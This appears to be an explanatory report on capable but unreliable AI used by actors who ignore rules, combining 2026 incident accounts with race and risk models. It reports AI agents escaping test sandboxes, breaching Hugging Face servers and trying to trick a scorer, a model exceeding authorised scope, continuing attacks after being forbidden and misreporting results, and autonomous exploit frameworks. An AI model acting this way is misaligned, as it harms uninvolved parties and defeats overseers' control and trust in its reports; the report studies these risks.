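# Powerful but unreliable AI in the hands of actors who ignore the rules

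## Who are the non-compliant actors, and what is a risky AI system?

A risky AI system is one that is capable enough to be very valuable to whoever runs it, but that sometimes fails, or acts outside its instructions, in ways that can hurt the user or other people. A non-compliant actor is any person, company, group or state that does not follow the AI rules that apply to it, or that no such rules cover. Some criminals, traders, political groups and armed forces fit this definition. A careful developer withholds a risky system, restricts it or keeps working on it, but a non-compliant actor may do none of these. The subject is closely related to two older ones, AI accidents and the malicious use of AI, and draws on both.

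### Two events of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran the models with fewer safeguards than its products have, in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models found flaws in an internal server that supplied software packages, reached the internet through it, and used it to share discoveries between separate runs of the test. Looking for the test's answers, they then combined login credentials left exposed online with previously unknown flaws to run their own code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging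 Face made the intrusion public on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its investigators connected the alarm to the intrusion a day later.

The intrusion took great skill but achieved nothing, even towards the agents' own goal. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined it independently. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned channel. They had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, and they spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. Most already had the flag. Some had read in the test's public code that the scorer also checks whether a solution used the intended flaw, and the agents kept attacking to pass that check, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include it. The impossible tasks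 seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board.

Two months later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October inside ChatGPT and the coding product Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and prone to going beyond the authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model had also become better at finishing hard jobs, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes an improvement in "model laziness", the habit of stopping short of a complete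 result. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. The fault is closely related to the persistence that buyers of such a system pay for.

OpenAI had reasons to stop, since it had customers and a reputation to protect and had been through an embarrassing summer. Others with a comparable system might not have those reasons. OpenAI wrote in August that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon reach comparable capabilities, and that others might deliberately use them for attacks. OpenAI was not a neutral forecaster, because it was explaining its own accident, but Google's investigators have since found attackers who run their own agents.

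### Models, agents and open weights

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters, called weights, that are learned from data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A large language model (LLM) takes in and produces text, including computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

Most developers of frontier models keep the weights (the trained parameters) on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Developers lose these controls when anyone can download, run and alter a model's weights, as with open-weight models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey requested by governments that drew on more than 100 experts, found that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent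 and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a policy institute.

Open models also help defenders. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf told a conference in Helsinki that his company first tried to analyse the July attack with closed models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work and it had to switch to an open model. The attacking agents, by contrast, ran with reduced restrictions.

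An AI agent is a model connected to tools so that it can carry out many steps without a human directing each one. An agent framework is the software that connects one or more models to tools and gives them tasks. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) contrasted agents, which act by themselves in pursuit of open-ended goals, with ordinary tools such as hammers, which people use for their own purposes. They noted that somebody may give an agent a dangerous goal.

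An AI system's risk depends only partly on its model, because the software and instructions around the model also affect how it behaves. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Adding the framework and standing instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. This is OpenAI's own figure for one kind of behaviour, and other protections may have less effect. Still, it suggests that someone who obtains a model's weights without these protections may get a system that behaves much worse than the one the developer sells.

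### Doing the task badly, and doing something else

A risky AI system can do its task badly or do something nobody asked for. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction between reliability problems and loss of control, both of which they call malfunctions.

Criminals often run into the plainer kind of failure. In May 2026 Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, an attack on a flaw that has no fix yet. The exploit bypassed two-factor login in a popular administration tool, and the group planned to use it on a mass scale. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), errors in the implementation probably interfered with the plan. The code also contained a severity score that the model had made up. The errors may have been the criminals' own as much as the model's.

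Bad work can also burden outsiders. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language common on websites, fixed two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work then appeared online, and security staff had to check each one, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

Unrequested action is harder to measure, but the UK government's AI Security Institute tested for it in simulated networks, using GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor that OpenAI did release. Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others then install) in 29.2 per cent of runs, though nobody had asked for one. The figure was 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on a smaller set. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds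 that in some runs the model kept attacking after the testers explicitly told it that anything unlisted was out of bounds. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

These numbers cover only three models from one company, so they cannot establish a general pattern, but they raise the possibility that one kind of failure becomes less common as models improve while the other becomes more common. Models now invent facts less often, according to the press release for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AAP carried. They may be acting outside their instructions more often, or at least with greater consequences, because a more capable agent can do more when it strays. The July incident was also not isolated. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions,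 escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

The difference matters a good deal for a non-compliant actor. The user bears most of the loss when an agent does its task badly, but when it attacks a stranger's server, much of the loss is external harm, meaning harm to people other than the user. A model that misreports what it has done, as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes did, can hide either failure from the user, the only person in a position to stop it.

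### How far the law reaches

Non-compliant actors differ most in what the law can do to them. Some hide their identity, so the threat of a long prison sentence does little to deter them. In November 2026, Google's threat researchers described a server that its operator had left open to the internet. The server held exploit_agent, a framework connected to several models, some of them frontier models. The framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looks for the flaw that the update repairs, drafts an exploit and runs it, with no human involved between steps. The server also held data stolen from victims, and comments in Russian. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that Google named neither the operator nor the victims, and did not establish that the framework's exploits were used to steal the data.

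A company with assets and a reputation, by contrast, is easy for prosecutors to find and has something to lose. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that on 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI rejects them. This kind of exposure gives managers a reason not to rush, though it doesn't guarantee that a firm will be careful.

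Governments write the law, can exempt themselves from it, and can ignore the laws of other states. Hendrycks and colleagues worried about both "top-down" misuse of AI by governments, for surveillance and propaganda, and "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. They warned against guarding against only one, because if states confine AI to a trusted few in order to stop terrorists, those few gain the means to entrench themselves. State-linked users often hide as well. Google saw several groups trying out open-source attack frameworks, including criminals after money and suspected Chinese espionage groups, and one group with links to China was building its own framework. Khaama Press mentions Iranian and North Korean groups in the same report. If the suspicions are right, such groups are anonymous like criminals but also have a government's protection.

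An actor can be non-compliant without committing a crime. Breaking into a server is illegal wherever computer-crime law applies, with or without AI. But an actor can also exploit a gap in the rules. If a rule applies only when a developer releases a model to the public, a developer who runs the model internally stays within the rule, whatever the model does. The model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. An actor may also be in a country where the rule does not apply. Better enforcement helps against actors who break a rule, but it does little against foreign actors whose own governments will not cooperate. It does nothing about gaps, which legislators have to close.

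### Misuse and recklessness

Misuse means the user intends harm, whereas recklessness means the user knowingly risks harming others for some gain.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is an early account of misuse, which it defines loosely as all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It sorts the threats into digital, physical and political ones. Its central forecast is that AI will do work that had needed skilled people, making attacks cheaper, so more actors will attack more targets more often. It leaves out unintended harm and the "race to the bottom" in which competitors skimp on safety to get ahead.

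Hendrycks and colleagues included what had been omitted. They divided the causes of an AI catastrophe into intentional, structural, accidental and internal (AI systems escaping human control), and wrote that recklessness could be as dangerous as malice. Their example is a research team that publishes a biology model in the hope of saving lives, although others could use it to make weapons. When many teams could publish such a model, the least cautious team determines whether it is published.

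Attackers' use of AI agents has advanced since both works appeared. In 2023 the standard example of a rogue agent was ChaosGPT, a project that turned GPT-4 into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity". It collected material on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but it could neither plan far ahead nor hack computers. In 2026, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers used agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. Help Net Security reports that Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. The rise alone does not show that AI caused it, and Google's more sweeping statements warrant some caution because it sells AI-based defences.

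How to classify the Hugging Face incident is debatable. Nobody at OpenAI intended it, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says one internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what was happening. That looks more like negligence, a failure to see what one should have seen, than recklessness. Anyone who has read the published reports and now runs comparable agents without monitoring them does not have the same excuse, because they know what may happen.

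One act can be both misuse and recklessness. The operator of exploit_agent evidently meant to break into other people's websites. The operator also let the framework write and launch exploits unsupervised, and so accepted the risk that it would do other damage, such as crashing a system that people depended on or spreading to a machine that was never a target. Google reported no such side effects, but a user who is willing to harm the intended victims has little reason to take precautions to protect bystanders.

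## When does it pay to use a system that may fail?

Unreliability deters users only to the extent that they pay for the failures themselves. Take a criminal who sends an AI agent to break into company accounts. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. A success brings in a gain G, and a failure costs the criminal a loss L. On average, attempts pay when

p × G > (1 − p) × L

Suppose, for illustration, that a criminal's agent succeeds once in ten attempts, a success is worth $50,000, and a failure costs $100 in computing time and abandoned accounts. The average attempt then brings in $5,000 and loses $90, for a profit of $4,910. One success covers the cost of 500 failures, so the criminal has good reason to keep running the agent, even though few companies could sell a product that fails nine times out of ten.

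Suppose each failure also does $20,000 of damage to other people, for instance by crashing a server that a clinic relies on. This harm averages $18,000 per attempt, so the criminal still makes $4,910, but the total for everyone is −$13,090. If the $50,000 is stolen, the victim loses what the criminal takes, and the total falls to −$18,090.

The criminal breaks even at a success rate of L/(G + L), or about 0.2 per cent. If external harm is also counted, and the gain is not simply stolen, the break-even rate is about 29 per cent. Between these two rates, running the agent profits its user but does harm on balance. Better models do not necessarily help. If the success rate rises from 1 to 20 per cent, the criminal's profit per attempt grows from about $400 to about $9,900, but the total, including external harm, is still negative.

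A company with customers and a reputation might lose $1 million from the same failure, through lawsuits and cancelled contracts. With the same $50,000 gain, it would need a success rate above 95 per cent. Unreliability can therefore stop one user of a system but not another. Anonymity and having few assets keep L low, as do failures that are easy to discard, such as an exploit that doesn't run. An expected penalty would raise L, and the section on deterrence covers whether penalties do so in practice.

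The formula describes an average, so it is a good guide for someone who can try thousands of times but a poor one for an army that might lose a battle on the first attempt. It also assumes that users know their own odds. The consequences of deploying a dangerous system are hard to assess, and AI Safety Fundamentals, a course on AI risk, lists misjudgment first among the reasons an organisation might deploy one. An agent that misreports its own results makes misjudgment more likely.

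### Racing with fewer precautions

A user can wait for a better system unless competitors might take the gain first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem that later researchers have often extended.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can overtake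 others by taking fewer precautions when μ is low.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level, s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, it adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

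If teams know only their own capability x, each chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they have little chance of winning otherwise. The disaster risk is 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ is below en − e + 1.

If everyone's capability is public, the outcome depends on the lead Δ that the best team has over the second. The second team could catch up by setting its safety Δ below the leader's safety s. It would then succeed with probability s − Δ, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to catch up. Averaged over all possible leads, the disaster risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) for μ up to e, with a correction term above that.

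With a capability range μ of 1, the formulas give these disaster risks:

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Their own capability | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row, for two teams and for five. The risk is always lowest when teams are ignorant, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except in the private-information case when μ is high. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

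The model fits non-compliant actors imperfectly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) notes that it sets every team's payoff after a disaster to zero, which assumes that the disaster hurts all of them equally. A criminal whose failures mostly hurt strangers has less reason to hold back and might take no precautions.

Such a rival can have a large effect on a careful team. The following example uses the model's rules but does not appear in Armstrong and colleagues' paper. A reckless rival sets its safety to 0, and a cautious team leads it by 0.3 in capability. The cautious team can win only if its safety is below 0.3. At 0.29 it wins, with a 71 per cent chance of causing a disaster, whereas at 0.31 it loses and the rival's system is certain to cause one. So the cautious team does best by cutting its safety to just under 0.3. Against a rational rival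 with an enmity of 0.5, the same lead would have let the team keep its safety at 0.6.

This is an extreme case, because the cautious team in the model cannot stop the rival or protect anyone from its system. A later section covers whether cautious actors really must keep pace.

Bova and colleagues used the model to test a remedy, the windfall clause, under which developers promise to donate a share of any extremely large profits. Losing the race then matters less, because part of the winner's prize goes to causes that the loser also values. In the model, this is equivalent to lowering enmity. If firms pledge half the prize and regard a rival's donations as 20 per cent as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to about 0.56. A leader with a lead of 0.3 can then maintain a safety level of 0.54 instead of 0.3. Bova and colleagues also found that firms gain most from adopting the clause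 when the race is most dangerous.

But to get firms to sign, they propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor has joined. This works well for a handful of known companies. If a single competitor stays out, the pledges never come into force, and an anonymous competitor can't be asked to sign.

### When being caught makes no difference

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which developers copy whatever has worked for others. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions, which costs money, or ignores them and moves faster. Developers share a small benefit b in every round, and whoever finishes first takes a large prize B. A developer that always ignores the precautions has a probability r of suffering a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The probability is proportionally lower for one that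 ignores them only some of the time. A developer that ignores the precautions in a given round may also be caught, and then it earns nothing from that round.

The population contains developers who are always safe, developers who are always unsafe, and conditional developers who start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Successful strategies spread by imitation.

In a short race the prize, averaged over the rounds, is worth far more than the benefit from any one round. Let v be the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development. When two safe developers meet, each expects half the prize. When two unsafe developers meet, each also expects half, but they finish v times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − r. All-round safety is therefore better for the developers as a group when 1 > v(1 − r), or

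r > 1 − 1/v

Safe conduct spreads only under a stricter condition. An unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, and the safe one gets almost nothing. Adding up the results against both kinds of opponent, Han and colleagues find that safety wins out when

r > 1 − 1/(3v)

These two boundaries create three zones. If unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are at setback risks of 0.33 and 0.78. In the "compliance zone", above 0.78, safety is better for the group and also spreads. In the "innovation zone", below 0.33, unsafe development is better for the group and also spreads. In the "dilemma zone", between the two, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads. Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs regulation only in the dilemma zone, and that rules could do harm in the innovation zone.

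The chance of being caught appears in neither formula. In the model, a developer who is caught loses one round's benefit but stays in its place in the race and can still win the prize. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the benefit is 4 per round and the prize is 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 100 per round, so losing the benefit a few times makes little difference. The result for the short race stayed the same when they extended the punishment over several rounds.

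This kind of enforcement is useless in a short race, but another kind could work. If being caught meant losing the prize, detection would work much like a setback. With a setback risk of 0.5 and a separate 0.6 chance of losing the prize to the authorities, an unsafe developer would have a 0.8 chance of losing everything, just above the 0.78 boundary. Han and colleagues did not model this, but it follows from their formula.

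In the long race, the same prize is spread over a million rounds and is worth only 0.01 per round, so the steady benefit of 4 is nearly all that matters. What is best for the group no longer depends on speed, but it does depend on the chance of being caught. With Han and colleagues' values for the benefit and for the cost of safety, the group does better with safe conduct when the setback risk is above 0.5 if unsafe developers are never caught, or above 0.33 if they are caught half the time. Safe conduct spreads easily in this race, even in some cases where the developers would be better off taking more risks. A firm that depends on repeat customers resembles a developer in the long race, while a gang that wants to use a software flaw before the vendor fixes it is closer to one in the short race.

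"Better for the group" here means a higher average payoff for the developers, which is how Han and colleagues measure welfare. In an extension of their model, one developer's setback also hurts the others, but this did not move the boundaries in the short race. Neither version counts people outside the race, so the innovation zone can include cases where every developer profits but bystanders lose more than the developers gain.

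More competitors make the dilemma worse. With five teams, the lower boundary stays at 0.33 but the upper one rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. It also matters who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the race on networks in which each developer competes only with its neighbours. When all developers had the same number of neighbours, little changed. When a few had many more connections than the rest, unsafe conduct became much rarer in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry through a few well-connected members. This seems plausible for AI companies, but it would be harder with actors who hide from regulators and from one another.

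### What people do in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a similar game for money. They analysed data from 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between safe development, which moved it one step per round, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average. The company that went furthest won a prize, but if it had chosen unsafe development, it could then suffer a setback and lose its earnings. The maximum probability of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

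The researchers had preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. In Han and colleagues' model these levels lie on opposite sides of the 0.78 boundary, so behaviour should have changed sharply, although the two games are not identical. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

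When an opponent had just played unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same rose by about 80 to 90 per cent, at least for participants who had played safe and were level in the race. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among pairs who had both just played safe, participants who were ahead were less likely to play unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers chose after seeing their main predictions fail, and a few minutes of online play are a limited guide to how a company or a gang behaves. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that raising the risk to the user is enough to make people careful when they can see a rival neglecting safety.

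*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies and to language models as players. It points out that, under the rules, every company that plays unsafe builds up risk, but only one that finishes first or ties for first can suffer the setback. A company that plays unsafe and loses avoids the setback, so it risks little by gambling, like the criminal with the $100 loss.

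### When everyone shares the danger

A company may ignore harm to others, like the single user, and also fear losing to a rival, like the racing team. Gan (2026) tried to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, several AI labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on research. Faster research raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's stake, but each lab counts only its own share of that added danger. If there are three equal labs, each counts a third. A lab that arrives first is also more likely to win a commercial prize.

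In the main scenario, three racing labs get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this stretch to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. The risk is higher when the labs race because they compete for a prize and because each ignores the danger it poses to the others. Removing only the competition would close over 90 per cent of the gap in risk. Removing it after the other force would close less of the gap, and its average share across the two orders is 65 per cent. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the average share is 44 per cent.

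The scenario is not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that labs would race as fast as the scenario assumes. The contest's share is therefore large partly because it includes all the speed that the other forces can't explain. If the dangerous period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed behaviour.

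The split is still useful for thinking about other actors. A criminal with many possible victims may not be competing for a single prize, and bears far less than a third of the danger. Such criminals probably use unreliable systems mostly because they ignore harm to others. This affects which remedies could work. Sharing the prize reduces the pressure to race, so it wouldn't deter someone who isn't racing.

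Shared danger can also lead rivals to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The paper compares two patterns of behavior, racing and keeping pace with safety. If the risk is low, only racing is stable. If it is intermediate, either pattern can be stable. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, because a firm does better by pausing even when its rival does not. Purely selfish firms might therefore slow down without any government telling them to.

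The restraint depends on each firm losing its own profits in a disaster. A user whose income would survive the disaster, or who doesn't believe in the danger, acts as if the risk were low and keeps using the system. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, both exposed to the same disaster, so it doesn't cover a third party who isn't exposed.

Fudenberg and Koh's results on information seem to contradict those of Armstrong and colleagues. In Armstrong's older model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and can use information only to judge how much risk they need to take, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting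 and can also use it to respond to a rival who cheats. AI development is continuous, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic for known companies, but it offers little help with actors whose progress nobody can observe.

### Does the winner take all, and does safety cost speed?

In most of these models, coming first brings a large prize. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lets the prize range from 0 (no advantage to the winner) to 1 (the winner takes everything) in a model of countries deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. The prize depends partly on how hostile the countries are and how quickly a technical lead turns into military power. The paper argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium.

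Many non-compliant actors are clearly not competing for a single prize. One fraudster's success leaves plenty of victims for the next. Trading and elections are closer to a race, because a trader who profits from a price difference may use it up, and a political group can win an election only if its opponents lose. In Armstrong's model, enmity falls to zero if there is no advantage in being first, and every team chooses complete safety. The fraudster would not, because the damage falls on other people. A race can explain why a careful actor takes fewer precautions than it would like, but a user with little to lose may take none even without a rival.

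The second assumption, that safety slows its user down, is built into both Armstrong's score and Han's speed advantage. It is reasonable for precautions such as long testing, human approval of each step, or holding a model back. OpenAI faced a similar trade-off inside the model itself when it had difficulty balancing persistence with staying within the authorised task. Gan's calculations suggest that labs would find it hard to avoid the trade-off by putting more resources into safety without slowing down. Even if every lab gave a quarter of its computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe in the main scenario would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent.

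Some kinds of safety also make a system perform better. The criminals whose exploit Google caught in May 2026 would have benefited from code with fewer errors. The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days on a problem they had mostly already solved, and would have saved time by staying within the test. Whether or not they obey the law, users have a strong incentive to fix failures that waste their money or time, but much less incentive to pay for controls that mainly protect strangers. Over time, this would tend to give non-compliant actors systems that work better for them without being much safer for anyone else, though no source here measures whether that is happening.

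Gan finds that if every lab published its findings immediately, racing labs would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its research added. This is an ideal case, since Gan notes that real publications are delayed and also reach foreign rivals. They would reach criminals too, and the model leaves out what criminals might do with them.

### Many actors, each with a small risk

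Models of races usually have two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of states racing to build AI with general human-level abilities, justifies this by pointing to the United States and China, but accepts that private actors and smaller states may also take part. Numbers matter even if the actors never compete or hear of one another. If each of N actors has an independent probability q of causing a serious accident, the probability of at least one accident is

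1 − (1 − q)^N

With 20 actors who each have a 5 per cent risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 64 per cent. Halving either the number of actors or each actor's risk lowers it to about 40 per cent. Improving the average actor is less effective if one of them stays reckless. If 19 of the 20 reduce their risk to 1 per cent but the last has a risk of 50 per cent, the chance of at least one accident is still 59 per cent. It would be 18 per cent if the last actor also came down to 1 per cent.

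The calculation assumes that the actors' accidents are independent, which is doubtful when many people run the same model. Suppose that all 20 actors use one open-weight model with a hidden flaw, and that there is a 5 per cent chance of something triggering it everywhere at once. The chance of any accident is then only 5 per cent, but all 20 actors would have one together. The expected number of accidents is still one, as it is when the risks are independent, but rare simultaneous accidents may be harder to recover from than frequent single ones. In reality, the risks are probably partly shared. The agents in the Hugging Face incident shared their discoveries through a common channel, so a method found by one could spread to hundreds of others.

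Bad decisions, like accidents, become more likely as the number of actors grows, even when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing dangerous research. Each member wants to act only if the action is good for all, but each makes some error in judging it. The unilateralist's curse is that, if the action is harmful, the member who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens.

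The idea comes from auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, an action has a true value of −1, and each person estimates that value with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. A single person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the action to be good. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50 per cent with four people and, by the same formula, about 97 per cent with 20. Bostrom and colleagues' historical example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a few rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. Many others could have brought rabbits over and had not.

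The curse can occur without greed, malice or a race. A person who releases a dangerous model, sincerely believing that openness does more good than harm, could be an example. Self-interest adds to the problem, because a user who ignores harm to others will act even when everyone correctly estimates that the total value is negative.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, for example by following a majority vote or existing law. They also calculate how cautious rational people should be when they can't communicate, assuming that the true values of actions vary around zero as much as the errors in estimating them. If only one person can act, they should do so on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an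 estimate above 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* builds on this kind of reasoning to argue that the curse afflicts people who forget their own fallibility, and is not a flaw in collective action as such.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a more basic objection, that lone action has often turned out well. It draws on an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that history does not clearly support their principle. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have disagreed. They reply that successful dissenters may be better remembered than failed ones, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection has some force against a general rule of deference, but less against caution about releasing an AI model's weights, because nobody can recall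 copies that others have downloaded, and one mistake may outweigh several successes.

The principle is difficult to apply in practice to actors who don't comply. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five countries that could each alter the world's climate. Four agree to be bound by a vote. The fifth wants to vote too, but will go ahead whatever the result. They ask whether the four should let it take part, and suggest that excluding it might encourage countries to accept such votes, but the excluded country would still be able to act.

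## How do such actors get capable AI, and can the supply be cut off?

Someone willing to run a risky AI system can download an open-weight model, open an ordinary account and lie about its purpose, use another customer's account, steal a model's weights, or train a model on bought or smuggled chips. A small gang can download a model or get access to an account, but stealing weights or training a capable model usually takes the resources of a state or a large company.

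### Open-weight models

Downloading is the hardest route to close, because nobody can undo a release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that once the weights are public, developers permanently lose the ability to monitor the model, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. They can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got around the refusals with a few repeat attempts.

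Researchers want to build models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses, or that run only on particular hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates both ideas "Low" for technological readiness, meaning they lack even working prototypes. It rates limiting the release of dangerous models "High" because there is no technical hurdle. There is a political hurdle, however, because many of the strongest open models come from China, and a Western rule would not bind their developers.

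Attackers often choose models that are not the most capable. In November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an agent framework for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) that criminals and spies had adopted. ARTEX has no model of its own, and according to The Vanguard USA, a news site, the FBI found that users mostly connected it to Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. These models are cheap and capable enough, and they showed no guardrails when a request looked like a security test. Withholding only the weights of the most capable models would leave these attackers with the models they already prefer.

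ARTEX also shows that withdrawing software may not stop it from spreading once others have copied it. Its developer made the public code unavailable on 8 October after reports of abuse, but the framework kept spreading through copies and a commercial version. By early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 of its control panels on the open internet. ARTEX is software, not a set of model weights, but people can copy weights in the same way.

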